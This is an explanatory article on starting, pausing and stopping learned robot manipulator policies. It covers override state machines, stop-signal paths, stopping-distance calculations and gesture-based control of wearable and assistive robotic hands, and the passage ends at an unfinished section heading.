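# Operator Override of a Learned Robot Policy: Starting, Pausing and Stopping an Agent That Controls Part of a Manipulator

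## Starting, pausing and stopping a learned robot policy

A robot manipulator is an arm, with its gripper or hand, made of links and motor-driven joints. Each independent way it can move is a degree of freedom, usually one joint, and research arms often have seven. Engineers traditionally programmed these motions in advance, but many manipulators now run a learned policy, which is a function fitted to data that turns sensor readings into motion commands many times a second. A learned policy can cope with a mug in a new place, but it can also fail in ways its makers did not foresee, so a person usually stays on hand to start, pause, correct or stop it.

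Operator override is any act by which the operator's command replaces, changes or ends the policy's command. Several layers of software and electronics sit between the policy and the motors, and most of them keep working for a while after the layer above stops sending commands. In some systems, the policy drives only some of the manipulator's joints and the operator drives the rest, so "stop" can apply to either set of joints or to the whole machine.

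### One control cycle

Consider an arm that is reaching for a mug. Cameras and joint sensors measure where the mug and the arm are. The policy takes these measurements and outputs a command, often a target angle for each joint. A joint controller compares the target with the measured angle and works out how hard each motor should push. The arm moves, the sensors take new readings, and the cycle starts again. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot control, give a common form of the joint controller:

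u = K(q_target − q) + B(q̇_target − q̇) + f

Here u is the motor torque, q the measured joint angle and q̇ its speed. K is a stiffness, B a damping factor, and f an extra torque that can compensate for gravity or friction. For example, if K were 200 newton-metres per radian, a stationary joint 0.05 radians (about three degrees) short of its target would receive 10 newton-metres of corrective torque. The equation also explains why an arm need not go limp when its policy stops sending targets. If the last target stays in force, the motors keep pulling towards it, and they pull harder the further something pushes the arm away.

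The stages of the cycle run at different speeds. In *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026), a system in which a person corrects household robots while they work, a single-arm robot's cameras deliver 30 images a second, and the action loop runs at the same rate. The software client that communicates with the arm runs 100 times a second. Franka makes the arm, and its control interface accepts commands 1,000 times a second, according to the company's *Overview*. The policy is much slower, making a new plan only after the robot has carried out eight actions, which takes about 0.27 seconds.

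Those eight actions come from an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands that a policy issues together. Chunks exist largely because big models are slow. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) gives the example of π0, a policy with three billion parameters that aims to supply a command every 20 milliseconds. On a fast graphics card, it spends 46 milliseconds on an early stage of its calculation, before it generates any actions. If the robot waited for each result, it would visibly halt between chunks, so many systems let it carry out the current chunk while the model computes the next. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) points out that a chunk of 50 actions may cover one second but does not contain 50 fresh decisions. Some of the robot's next movements have therefore already been computed when an operator decides to stop it.

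Ai and colleagues train their policies on human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains a policy by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. After training, an RL policy occupies the same place in the control cycle as any other policy, and a stop button acts on it in the same way. During training, a second, slower loop runs around the control cycle. *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026) describes such a loop on a real robot, with phases for reset, readiness, inference, execution, labelling and updating. The program updates the policy while the operator resets the scene, and a barrier in the code prevents the next attempt from starting with a half-updated policy. A person who stops and restarts such a robot may therefore be starting a slightly different policy. The override can also contribute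 to the change. In *Res-HIL* (2026), which applies RL to dexterous manipulation, the operator may replace the policy's action at any time, and the program stores these corrections alongside the original demonstrations as training data.

### Three ways to divide a manipulator

A person and a policy can each control different joints of a manipulator. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) cites a prosthetic wrist that a vision system keeps turning to suit the object, while the user decides when to move to the next phase and carries out the final grasp. Stopping the automatic part of such a device leaves the user's part working. The designer then has to choose whether the joints that the automatic part controlled hold their angle, go slack or follow the user.

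The operator and the robot can also take turns through traded control, in which only one of them commands a given joint at a time. *A System for Traded Control Teleoperation of Manipulation Tasks* (Oh, Schäfer and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated version. The user makes a reaching gesture, a trained classifier infers which object the user wants to grasp and from which side, and the robot then carries out the grasp alone. Only the recognition is learned, and a conventional planner generates the motion. Traded control makes stopping easier because there is only one source of commands to cut off at any moment.

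Finally, they can act on the same motion at once, either through forces on a common instrument or by mixing commands. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (2026) gives a formula for mixing:

v = (1 − α) v_policy + α v_operator

The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the operator's authority. The software computes it from the size of the operator's input, so authority shifts to the operator as soon as the input device moves. The software also smooths α over time. If the learned skill drives the hand forward at 0.10 m/s and the operator pushes back at 0.10 m/s, the hand stands still at α = 0.5 and retreats at 0.06 m/s at α = 0.8.

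Under this formula, an operator who holds the input device still or lets go of it has almost no authority, so the learned skill keeps moving the robot. Other blending schemes set the weight by the software's confidence about the user's aim, and Oh and colleagues point out that the user then loses authority when that confidence is high. An operator can correct a motion through blending but needs a separate control to stop the robot. The symbol α is also easy to misread, because in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), α = 1 means full robot control, the reverse of its meaning in the lunar formula.

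Turns and mixtures overlap. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) notes that a blend whose weight jumps straight from 0 to 1 is a switch. A system can also change how it divides control during a task.

### Override as a state machine

Engineers often describe such systems as a state machine, which is a list of conditions the system can be in, with rules for moving between them. Six states are enough for most of the robots considered here. In *idle*, the policy is loaded but sends nothing. In *running*, it drives its joints. In *paused*, the software holds back the policy's commands while the motors stay powered. In *taken over*, the person commands joints that the policy was commanding. In *stopped*, a stop condition is in force. In *resuming*, the policy prepares to drive again.

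| Transition | What sets it off | Does it need a human act? |
|---|---|---|
| Idle to running | A start command or key | Yes |
| Running to paused | A key, a pedal or a software monitor | Usually |
| Running or paused to taken over | A touch, trigger or key, plus live input from the operator | Yes |
| Taken over to resuming | The operator lets go or presses a key | Yes, though a dead sensor can mimic it |
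| Paused to resuming | A key or pedal | Yes |
| Resuming to running | A fresh plan from the policy | No |
| Any state to stopped | A stop control, a timer or a fault | No |
| Stopped to idle | A deliberate reset of the stop condition | Yes, after an emergency stop |

The right-hand column is deliberately asymmetric because a machine may stop itself for many reasons, but only a person who has looked at the scene should take it out of an emergency stop.

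Actual systems follow this plan with variations. LeRobot is a software toolkit for running learned policies. In its correction mode, the space bar pauses and resumes the policy, the tab key starts and ends a human correction, and the escape key ends the session, according to Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)*. The documentation of a smaller project, *Stage 0 — DAgger collection (limb)*, describes a stricter system, in which the operator uses two foot pedals and cannot switch directly between policy control and human control. Every switch passes through a pause in which neither the policy nor the operator moves the robot, so that the operator is in position before control changes.

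Following that rule takes time, and other designers have dropped it. With the interface of Ai and colleagues, the operator takes over immediately by touching the grip, and letting go returns control to the policy after 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, depending on the robot. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) uses a hand trigger similarly. The operator holds it to correct the robot and releases it to return control to the policy. This is convenient for collecting corrections, but it is the opposite of the dead man's switch on a lawnmower, which stops the machine when released. If an operator stumbles and drops the controller, the policy resumes. A broken cable can have the same effect in the system of Ai and colleagues, because the software treats a disconnected touch sensor, or touch data more than half a second old, as a released grip. The policy then resumes unless some other operator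 input is active. A design meant mainly for safety would more sensibly switch to *paused*.

Software can also start a takeover that only a person can complete. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robots. One walks the floor and can force any robot out of policy control with a portable keyboard. A trained model that predicts trouble can do the same. The robot then enters a standby state, and human control begins only when it receives motion data from the second person, who works remotely with a virtual-reality headset. Because there is one remote operator for twelve robots, the length of the standby depends on staffing as much as on software. A separate state locks the robot while someone resets the scene by hand.

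### Where a stop signal enters

A stop can act on the policy program, on the stream of commands to the robot, or on the power to the motors.

Ending the policy program stops the computation of new actions, but the robot may continue to carry out actions already in its queue. Large policies often run on a separate server, and *FASTER* (2026) describes how the robot's own computer keeps executing the current chunk of actions while the server calculates. *Pixel* (2026) presents a mobile robot for general household-style manipulation whose software retains a hold target when the queue runs empty, until another chunk arrives. The robot therefore finishes its queued movement and then stands still, powered and stiff. How long that takes depends on the chunk. In *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026), a chunk of 48 actions spans 0.8 seconds, and the program requests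 the next one after 24 actions, when 0.4 seconds of motion remain. Emptying the queue as part of the stop prevents this leftover movement. Zhai and colleagues purge old actions when a takeover signal arrives, and Ai and colleagues discard pending plans on their Franka arm both at takeover and at release.

Cutting the command stream acts closer to the motors, but the robot still does not stop immediately. Franka's *Minimum system and network requirements* says that its arm should receive a packet every millisecond. If packets carrying motion commands go missing, the arm extrapolates its motion at constant acceleration. If the missing packets carried torques, it reuses the last ones. It stops with an error only after about 20 missing packets in a row, or some 20 milliseconds. This grace period is reasonable because a single lost packet should not jolt the arm, but an arm that was speeding up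 when the cable came loose will briefly continue to do so. The effect also depends on where the cut occurs. In *Pixel*, an independent loop keeps supplying targets to the robot's controller, so a break between the policy and that loop is more like an empty queue than a broken cable.

Cutting motor power prevents any queued command or stale target from driving a motor. Momentum and gravity can still move the links until brakes or friction halt them, and Gao and colleagues warn that a power cut may release a load or destabilise the robot. Machinery standards therefore sort stops into categories by whether power is cut immediately, cut after a controlled halt, or left on. A general power cut also disables the joints the operator controls, which may be holding something up. Its great advantage is that it works even if the policy's program freezes, whereas a stop key inside that program would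 fail. Gao and colleagues note more generally that faults in shared computing, memory or power can disable a policy and its safeguards together.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

Suppose a robot hand moves at speed v and brakes with constant deceleration a. It covers ground at full speed until the brakes act, and then a further v²/2a while it slows down:

d = v(t_person + t_recogniser + t_path) + v²/2a

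The term t_person is the time a person takes to notice the danger and act. The recogniser's time is how long the system takes to identify the act as a stop, and t_path is how long the signal then takes to reach the brakes. In an example with invented values, the speed v is 1 m/s, the deceleration a is 5 m/s² and t_person is 0.4 seconds. If a gesture takes 0.2 seconds to recognise and the signal takes 0.1 seconds to pass through software, the manipulator travels 0.7 m at full speed and 0.1 m while braking, a total of 0.8 m. A wired button needs no recogniser, so with a t_path of 0.02 seconds the total is 0.52 m.

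Using the button instead of the gesture shortens the stopping distance by 28 cm, and the hand covers most of the remaining distance while the person reacts. Slowing the robot to 0.5 m/s has a larger effect, since the gesture then stops the hand in about 0.38 m, which is shorter than the button's stopping distance at full speed. If the gesture ends only the policy program and 0.4 seconds of full-speed motion remain in the queued chunk, the gesture's stopping distance grows from 0.8 to 1.2 m.

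The recognition time of 0.2 seconds may also be too short for gestures. The classifier of Oh and colleagues needed up to 70 per cent of the movement to identify the right object in every test grasp, and the movements lasted roughly two to five seconds. Those gestures chose an object, and a short stop sign should take less time, but the result shows that a recogniser may need to see most of a movement.

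The delay also varies. Gao and colleagues add up the times for sensing, preparation, inference, queueing, network and actuation, and require that the total have only a small, stated probability of exceeding a physical deadline. The same test applies to stopping. If an obstacle is 0.6 m away in the example above, the robot travels 0.4 m while the person reacts and 0.1 m while braking, which leaves 0.1 m, or 0.1 seconds, for everything else. The wired button meets this deadline, but the gesture misses it even with its average delay. A button whose signal shares a busy network might nearly always meet it but still miss it in an emergency.

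The touch-triggered takeover that Ai and colleagues call instant has a measurable delay. The sensor takes a sample every 16 milliseconds and registers a touch after three detections in a row, which takes 32 to 48 milliseconds. Sending the message to the computer and waiting for the next action step can add up to 38 more. On their two-armed robot, the command then shifts gradually from the policy's to the operator's over two seconds, which softens the command jump, the sudden change in commanded position when control passes. One second after the touch, the policy still contributes half of the command. At 1 m/s, the arm travels 10 cm for every tenth of a second of delay.

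## A wearable robotic hand switched by head gestures

A person who steadies a board with one hand and drills with the other has no hand free to press a stop button. In *One Body, Two Minds*, Koczy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried head gestures instead. They strapped a robotic hand with six degrees of freedom to the user's left forearm. The user moves the hand to an object with their own arm, and a learned policy closes the fingers around it. A nod then switches the held tool on or off, and a shake of the head opens the hand. This is traded control, since the policy and the user take turns commanding the same fingers.

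The policy is a diffusion policy, which generates a motion by refining random numbers in steps. It learned from demonstrations, with no RL. A demonstrator operated the hand remotely 50 times for each of five objects: a power drill, a lighter, a spray bottle, an infrared thermometer and an ice-cream scoop. The researchers marked in all 250 recordings when each grasp became secure and which finger or fingers work the tool. These labels allow the policy to estimate whether the object is secure and which finger should press, in addition to outputting changes in the joint angles. A stationary computer runs the policy. The user wears an augmented-reality headset on the forehead, which plays sounds and measures head movement.

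### From search to release

The policy runs continuously, and no gesture starts it. In the searching phase, the user moves the hand around and the fingers stay passive until a known object comes within reach. Bringing the hand close to the drill therefore acts as the start command, whether or not the user intends it. In the second phase, the fingers close and the policy keeps adjusting them while the user's arm moves.

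The third phase begins when the policy's estimate of how secure the grasp is, where 1 means secure, exceeds 0.8. The hand tightens its grip and the headset announces "grasped". Half a second after the estimate passes 0.8, the software picks the finger that will press the tool's trigger or button. In the fourth phase, the user nods once to activate the tool and again to deactivate it.

With most robots, the operator takes over by doing something, such as touching a grip. Here the software passes control to the user without being asked, so it is important that the audio announcement tells the user a nod will now start a drill. Participants rated the audio 6.14 out of 7, higher than the gestures or the system's responsiveness. But the announcement is based on an estimate by the same policy that closed the fingers, so if that estimate is wrong, the user hears "grasped" while the grip is loose.

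A head shake opens the hand in any phase, overriding the policy's prediction. The system then returns to the searching phase, and the policy may act again once the hand is fully open. In the state machine described earlier, the gesture leads back to *running*, never to *stopped*. A user who shakes their head because the hand is closing on the wrong object must therefore also move the hand away, or the fingers may close on it again. A latch that kept the hand open until the user gave a separate command would prevent this, but it would add a command to every ordinary use, because the same head shake ends each successful task.

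### Letting go of a running drill

The user is meant to nod to switch off the drill, put it down, and then shake their head to open the hand. A frightened user may shake their head first and release a tool that is still on, and what happens then depends on the tool.

An ordinary drill runs only while its trigger is pressed. When the robotic hand opens, the finger on the trigger should lift with the others and cut power to the motor, though the bit will still be turning as the drill falls. A lighter that needs constant pressure on its button would also go out as it fell. Koczy and colleagues do not report the order in which the fingers open or any test of releasing a running tool. If the gripping fingers let go before the trigger finger, the drill could twist in the hand under power. A drill with a lock that holds the trigger down would keep running after it landed.

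The researchers also modified both tools because the robotic hand was too weak to operate them. They altered the spring in the drill's button so that the button takes less force to press, and replaced the lighter's spark mechanism with an electronic one controlled by a hidden button. The original tools may therefore behave differently on release.

A safer release for such tools would have two steps. The first head shake would lift only the pressing finger, stopping the drill but keeping it in the hand, and a second would open the grip. Participants in the drilling task held the wooden board with their own right hand, so stopping the drill without dropping it would usually be better. The user also has one override that needs no software, pulling the whole arm away, which moves the drill too if the hand is still gripping it.

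### What the user study measured

Forty-four people from the local university tested the hand. All had two working hands, so the results concern how quickly people learn the system and provide little evidence of how much it would help someone with a disability. After 5 to 10 minutes of practice, each person attempted the same five tasks in three trials of up to seven minutes. The tasks were drilling a hole, lighting candles, spraying and wiping a whiteboard, measuring the temperature of hot water and scooping ice cream. Each trial used a different variant of the policy, in an order that varied between participants.

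The average trial time fell 23.3%, from 306 seconds to 235, with most of the improvement between the first and second trials. Task success rose from 84.5% to 89.1%, but this change is small enough to be due to chance. Four users who practised for longer, in a speed competition, reached an average best time of 58 seconds, compared with 40 seconds for a human baseline.

The three variants differed only in the backgrounds of their training images. The researchers filmed the demonstrations in front of a green screen, then replaced the green with random videos or photographs for two variants and left it unchanged for the third. Users completed 93.6% of tasks with the green-screen variant, against 83.6% and 84.5% with the others. Koczy and colleagues suspect that its narrow training made it close the fingers only when the view closely resembled a demonstration, so users had to position the hand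 more carefully. It was also the slowest on average, but the difference was not significant. The statistical tests assume separate groups of people, but every participant used all three variants, so the reported significance (p = 0.020) is only approximate.

If the explanation is right, a policy that closes the fingers only on a familiar view should start fewer unwanted grasps, and the user should need to override it with a head shake less often. But the study did not count unwanted grasps.

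A task counted as a success if the hand grasped the tool by itself, kept hold of it and operated it at the target, so the 93.6% success rate does not measure how reliably the gestures worked. A participant who had to nod three times before the drill started lost a few seconds but still succeeded. The researchers also did not measure how often the recogniser missed a head shake, how often it opened the hand without one, or how long the hand took to open.

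Participants instead rated the reliability of the head gestures, giving an average of 4.84 out of 7. They rated the responsiveness of the whole system at 4.11, close to the middle of the scale, where higher means less noticeable delay. Of the 25 people who reported discomfort, 16 blamed the tight headset, which participants noted "needed to be quite tight" for the gestures to register. Thirteen participants suggested improvements to the gesture control, including voice or muscle signals.

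An average rating also hides the fact that errors differ in their consequences:

| Gesture and situation | If the recogniser misses it | If it registers by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Nod, tool off | The tool stays off | The drill or lighter starts |
| Nod, tool running | The tool keeps running | The tool stops |
| Head shake, tool in hand | The hand keeps its grip | The tool falls |
| Head shake, fingers closing | The grasp continues | The hand opens and may close again |

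The nod carries an extra risk because it switches the tool both on and off. A user who nods to stop the drill and sees no effect may nod again. If the first nod was only slow to register, the second restarts the drill. Separate gestures for on and off would avoid this, but the user would have to learn one more gesture and the system would have to distinguish it from ordinary head movement.

### Counting missed gestures

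In *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures*, Zaman, Shi and Jiang (2026) did count failures on a similar device. Their prosthetic hand also runs a policy learned from demonstrations. A small motion sensor on the user's body detects a deliberate gesture, which closes the hand if it is open and opens it if it is closed. Fourteen able-bodied people and one man with a congenital limb difference tried three gestures to control both grasp and release.

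The hand failed to release on the first attempt in 10 of 211 trials with an elbow flap, 14 of 217 with a shoulder shrug and 30 of 203 with a wrist shake. Even the elbow flap failed about once in 21 trials, with people who were standing at a table and waiting for a cue. A startled person may well gesture less cleanly. The researchers did not count false triggers or record timing, but they informally estimate that waiting for a release gesture added one or two seconds to a cycle.

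A gesture that fails one time in 21 can still be better than no gesture. About 78% of releases succeeded when the policy decided by itself when to let go, compared with 95.7% in a hybrid mode in which the policy grasped and the user released with an elbow flap. Zaman and colleagues explain that vision-based systems typically treat closeness to a table as a sign that the user wants to let go, which makes it difficult to release an object in mid-air.

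The robotic thumb in *EgoThumb* (Hou, Fu and colleagues, 2026) relies entirely on such inference. It straps to the user's hand as an extra digit, and a policy trained from demonstrations determines from camera images when to grasp and let go. With objects placed in the same areas as during training, it succeeded in 90% of trials on the demonstrator's hand. Over a larger area, the average success rate fell to 53% for stirring tea and 17% for tipping a ball out of a cup. The foot sensors that controlled the thumb during the demonstrations are disconnected in normal use, so a user who wants it to let go has to make the scene look like the end of a task.

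The hybrid prosthesis has a stricter condition than the KTH hand for pausing the policy and accepting the release gesture. The last 30 readings from the fingertip force sensors must show force rising rapidly and then leveling off, as it does when an object cannot be squeezed further. This pattern is better evidence of a firm grip than the policy's own estimate, but requiring it prevents the gesture from interrupting a grasp that is still under way. After a release the policy resumes, again without a latch.

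Zaman and colleagues also built a mode in which a gesture immediately reverses whatever the hand is doing. This comes closer to a true stop, but only the participant with a limb difference tried it, and only informally. He preferred it to the other modes.

### The recogniser's trade-off

A recogniser that reacts to weaker evidence misses fewer gestures but makes more false detections. Koczy and colleagues do not give the settings of their head-gesture recogniser, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the software classifies 30 frames of head movement a second. It misses the gesture in 5% of frames during a real head shake, and wrongly detects one in 1% of frames during ordinary movement. If a single positive frame opened the hand, it would open by mistake about every three seconds during ordinary movement.

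Designers usually respond by requiring several positive frames in a row. Five frames take about 0.17 seconds, which adds directly to the recogniser's share of the stopping distance. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of five false detections in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, and the hand would open by mistake about once in ten years of continuous use. The cost appears on the other side:

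0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

So there is only a 77% chance that any given five consecutive frames of a real head shake all register. If the user keeps shaking for half a second, or 15 frames, the chance that at least one run of five consecutive frames registers rises to 99.6%.

A majority vote, which requires three positive frames out of any five, is less strict. It detects a real gesture in a given five frames 99.9% of the time, but it also causes a false opening about every hour and a half, which is far too often for a hand that holds a drill. Neither rule is best for every gesture. A designer might require a long, unbroken run of positive frames for a nod that switches the drill on, because a false detection would start the tool, and accept weaker evidence for a nod that switches it off.

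All these figures assume that misses are independent from frame to frame, which is not true of real recognisers. Suppose the headset is loose during one gesture in twenty, and the software misses every frame of those gestures and none of the others. The average miss rate per frame is still 5%. Any given five frames all register 95% of the time, up from 77%, but half a second of shaking also succeeds only 95% of the time, down from 99.6%. If the headset stays loose, the second and third attempts fail as well.

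False detections can cluster too. If they come in bursts of ten frames, for example when the user shakes their head at a colleague's question, every burst satisfies the five-frame rule. At the same average rate of 1%, the hand would open about every 33 seconds.

Errors in muscle-signal recognisers do cluster in this way. Yang, Shibata and colleagues (2023), in *High-density Electromyography for Effective Gesture-based Control of Physically Assistive Mobile Manipulators*, placed 64 electrodes on the forearms of 13 people and trained a classifier for ten gestures. It reached 99.6% accuracy on test data from the start of the session, but performance had dropped after about an hour because the electrodes had shifted and their electrical contact with the skin had changed. An error from a displaced electrode tends to recur until someone recalibrates the device, so repeating the gesture is unlikely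 to correct it.

### Muscle signals in a home

Some of the same researchers later used the method in the home of a man with quadriplegia. Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, gave him two fabric sleeves with 128 electrodes each, which detect the faint muscle activity that remains when he tries to move a paralysed wrist. Over twelve days he used them to drive a wheeled robot with an arm. A neural network classifies his gestures, but the robot's navigation and alignment aids use conventional planning and control methods to generate their motions.

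The sleeves' software makes a new prediction every 40 milliseconds and averages it with earlier ones. It issues a command only if at least six of the last eleven predictions agree, which takes roughly 240 to 440 milliseconds. Together, averaging and voting cut the false positive rate from 4.2% to 0.1% for the left arm and from 8.3% to 0.5% for the right, a reduction by a factor of at least 16. These measurements show the same trade-off between delay and false positives as the invented example.

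The delay is less dangerous here because, in room-navigation mode, the software multiplies the planner's speed by the strength of the user's forward or turning gesture. When the user relaxes, the product is zero and the planned motion ends. The software also treats any uncertain prediction as rest, so a missed gesture leaves the robot standing still, while the KTH hand keeps gripping if it misses a head shake. After a steady gesture, six rest predictions are enough to break the old majority, which takes about a quarter of a second. This scheme suits a muscle contraction, which the user can hold for as long as the robot should move. The KTH hand needs a toggle because its user can't nod continuously while drilling a hole.

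Clustered errors appeared in the home too. The researchers retrained the classifier a median of twice a day, most often because a sleeve had slipped. One day, after a night without sleep, the user appeared to miss several of the cues for recording gestures. Filtering cannot correct that kind of error. A researcher or caregiver could press a physical run-stop button on the robot's head, and the user could switch gesture control on and off with voice commands. Yang and colleagues report no safety-critical collisions, although the robot's arm once touched the user's torso because of an operating error, without injuring him.

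### How many trials would prove a stop reliable

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that a head shake fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the true failure rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 trials without a failure are therefore needed. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence after n such trials. A single failure raises the number needed to roughly 4,750.

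The KTH study contained 44 × 3 × 5 = 660 attempts to use a tool. Even if every attempt had ended with a head shake that worked first time, the study would have shown only that the failure rate was below about one in 220. The prosthesis was much further from the target, with 10 failures in 211 elbow flaps.

At one every ten seconds, 3,000 head shakes take only a little over eight hours. The difficulty is again independence. If one person makes them all in one afternoon, with one fit of the headset, they mostly test that fit. Spreading them over 44 people, at about 68 each, would be much better. But if the main danger is a badly fitting headset, each fitting counts as one trial, and 44 faultless fittings show only that fewer than about 7% of fittings are bad.

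False releases should be counted per hour of use, because they can happen whenever someone wears the device. Based on the average times, the trials in the KTH study total about 9.7 hours. With no false releases in that time, the rule of three would put the rate below about one every 3.2 hours. To show a rate below one in 100 hours, a tester would need 300 hours of wear without a false release, and those hours should include conversation, laughter and looking around a shop. The KTH trials took place in a busy laboratory where other people were talking, which is a reasonable start.

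### Brain signals, touch and an early traded-control system

Brain signals can also trigger an override. MIT CSAIL's *Supervising Robots with Muscle and Brain Signals* (2020) describes a robot that chose between targets in a mock drilling task while an electrode cap recorded the supervisor's brain activity. People produce a characteristic signal, the error-related potential, when they notice a mistake. When the software detected that signal, the robot stopped, and the supervisor then flexed a muscle to the left or right to scroll to the correct target. Seven people used the system without prior training.

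This removes the time needed to move a hand or head, but it does not let the operator stop the robot at an arbitrary moment. The brain-signal classifier was time-locked, so it examined the signal only at a known point relative to an event, such as the robot's choice of target. If a drill slips halfway through a hole, no such event marks when the software should check for surprise. The muscle classifier ran continuously.

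Touch works at any moment if the person is close enough. In a demonstration from *Robot Tactile Gesture Recognition Based on Full-body Modular E-skin* (2025), a worker assembling a metal frame pokes the robot's touch-sensitive covering to pause it and pokes it again to resume. Like the nod, the poke is a toggle, so detecting one poke twice could cancel a pause. The worker also has to touch the robot while it is moving.

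Oh and colleagues compared two settings for when the robot starts to plan in a simulated traded-control system. In one, the robot starts as soon as 80 predictions in a row agree on the object, after the software has ignored the first 300. In the other, it waits until the user has finished the gesture. For a sequence of three grasps, the early setting reduced the total waiting time from 14.5 to 10 seconds, but also reduced the share of correctly identified objects from 94% to 88%. The paper describes no gesture for stopping the robot once it has begun to move.

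### Reinforcement learning agents that use switches instead

All of these signals control either a policy trained from demonstrations or a robot with conventional motion control. No published system appears to use a recognised gesture to start and stop an RL agent that drives only some of the joints. The closest match uses a held switch instead of a gesture.

*Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation at Zero Added Cost* (Honerkamp, Mahesheka and colleagues, 2024) presents a system meant to simplify the remote control of wheeled robots with arms. The operator commands only the gripper's motion, using a joystick or pushing the arm directly. An RL agent drives the wheels and the lifting torso so that the arm can follow, and inverse kinematics, a standard calculation, determines the positions of the remaining arm joints.

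The agent is active only while the operator sends a signal. It pauses when the operator releases every joystick button or, when guiding the arm by hand, a deadman switch near the gripper. The signal that moves the gripper also permits the base to move, so the operator needs no separate command to start or stop the agent. The system doesn't have to recognise a gesture or wait for a run of frames. The control loop runs at about 30 cycles a second on one of the robots and 80 on another, so a release should reach the agent within a few hundredths of a second, not including braking time.

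With the joystick, the agent can scale the gripper's speed by a factor between 0.01 and 2, so the operator chooses the direction but only partly controls the speed. A precision mode caps the factor at 1, so the agent can slow the gripper but not speed it up. The agent also steers the base around obstacles, including the person guiding the arm. Pausing the agent suspends this avoidance, so a paused base will not move out of someone's way.

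Other RL systems also use switches. In *PAKT* (2026), the operator holds a button to pause the policy and guide the robot, whereas in Honerkamp and colleagues' system letting go stops the policy. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes a foot pedal that toggles between the policy and a human operator who controls the arm and hand. Training gives the designers of these systems a further reason to avoid gestures. The pedal's position labels each recorded step as human or autonomous, and the learning algorithm uses those labels to predict when a person would intervene. A gesture recogniser that missed one takeover in twenty would delay the operator and also train the policy as if nothing had been wrong.

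## The operator moves the arm and a learned policy moves the fingers

A five-fingered robot hand can have 20 joints, too many for an operator to command one by one while also steering an arm. *NestDex* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides control of the manipulator at the wrist. The operator moves a small leader arm, and its seven joint angles are sent as commands to the robot arm's seven joints. A learned policy moves the fingers. The operator regulates the policy with a clutch, a control with one degree of freedom that sets how far the hand should be through its movement.

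The policy's only inputs are the angle of each finger joint and how hard each motor is working, over the last 30 time steps. It runs 100 times a second, so this history covers 0.3 seconds. The policy has no camera, so it can detect an object in the hand only as resistance to the fingers.

Zhao and colleagues trained the policy on demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. Cameras tracked a person's bare hand, software translated its pose into joint angles for the robot hand, and the program recorded the robot's joint movements. Ten recordings were enough for one skill. The grasping skill came from recordings with a toy scallion, a toy radish, a water bottle and a paper cup. Other skills, each with its own policy, include pinching paper and pressing a button.

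### What the clutch does to the fingers

The software first converts the clutch reading c into a progress value p between 0 and 1:

p = (c − c_start) / (c_end − c_start)

It multiplies p by the length of the longest demonstration to get a target step. A counter tracks the step the fingers have reached and moves towards the target by at most one step per control cycle. When the counter has to rise, the policy reads the joints and issues a new finger command, which the program stores. When it has to fall, the program replays the stored commands in reverse. When the counter equals the target, the fingers hold their posture.

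Suppose a grasp takes 300 steps, or three seconds, and the operator pushes the clutch to its end in a fifth of a second. One second later, the operator sees that the thumb is on the wrong side of the bottle. If the operator holds the clutch still, the fingers keep closing, because the clutch sets their target at step 299 and they are only at step 100. The operator must bring the clutch back to a third of its travel to pause the fingers, and further back to open them. Holding the clutch still pauses the fingers immediately only if the operator has been moving it slowly enough for them to keep up.

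The fingers also cannot open faster than they closed. A hand that took three seconds to close takes three seconds to retrace the movement, which is slow if it has closed on somebody's finger. The reverse movement is a replay, so it does not adapt to an object that has shifted in the meantime. Forward replay was unreliable in a bottle-grasping test, where repeating the commands of one successful grasp worked in 3 of 10 trials, compared with 9 of 10 when the policy kept reading the joints.

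Zhao and colleagues do not say whether a spring returns the clutch when the operator lets go of it, or what the fingers do then. If the clutch stays where it is, the fingers finish moving to the target step and hold. If it springs back to the start, the hand reverses the whole grasp and drops the object.

A full return to step zero also makes the system select the next skill. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, uses the wrist camera image to make the selection, and the hand then moves to that skill's starting posture. An operator who drops the clutch could therefore see the hand release its object and then make a movement that nobody requested.

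### Six tasks with one operator

Zhao and colleagues compared the clutch with AnyTeleop, an existing system that tracks the operator's hand with a camera and copies its pose. The same operator made 20 attempts at each task with each system. The times below are per successful demonstration and include failed attempts and, for NestDex, the time spent recording the finger skills.

| Task | NestDex | AnyTeleop |
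|---|---|---|
| Pull out tongs and use them to put a toy carrot in a pan | 100%, 44 s | 0% |
| Open a bin and drop a bottle in | 100%, 41 s | 50%, 89 s |
| Carry two blocks to a bin at once | 100%, 36 s | 30%, 122 s |
| Put a toy scallion in a pot, then move the pot | 100%, 43 s | 75%, 55 s |
| Toast a slice of bread and serve it, with two arms | 100%, 327 s | 0% |
| Punch a sheet of paper and file it in a binder, with two arms | 100%, 222 s | 0% |

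The gap is large, but 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. AnyTeleop also required the operator to keep a hand in front of a camera while moving the leader arm, so a data glove might have been a stronger baseline. The more serious omission for override is that the researchers did not count how often the operator reversed the clutch, or how often a reversal rescued a bad grasp.

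The clutch is available only while people record demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues use the recordings to train a second policy that controls the arm and the hand together. In 20 runs of each of the four single-arm tasks, the best version of this policy succeeded 75% to 100% of the time. A supervisor would need a different way to interrupt it.

### Selecting a finger skill instead

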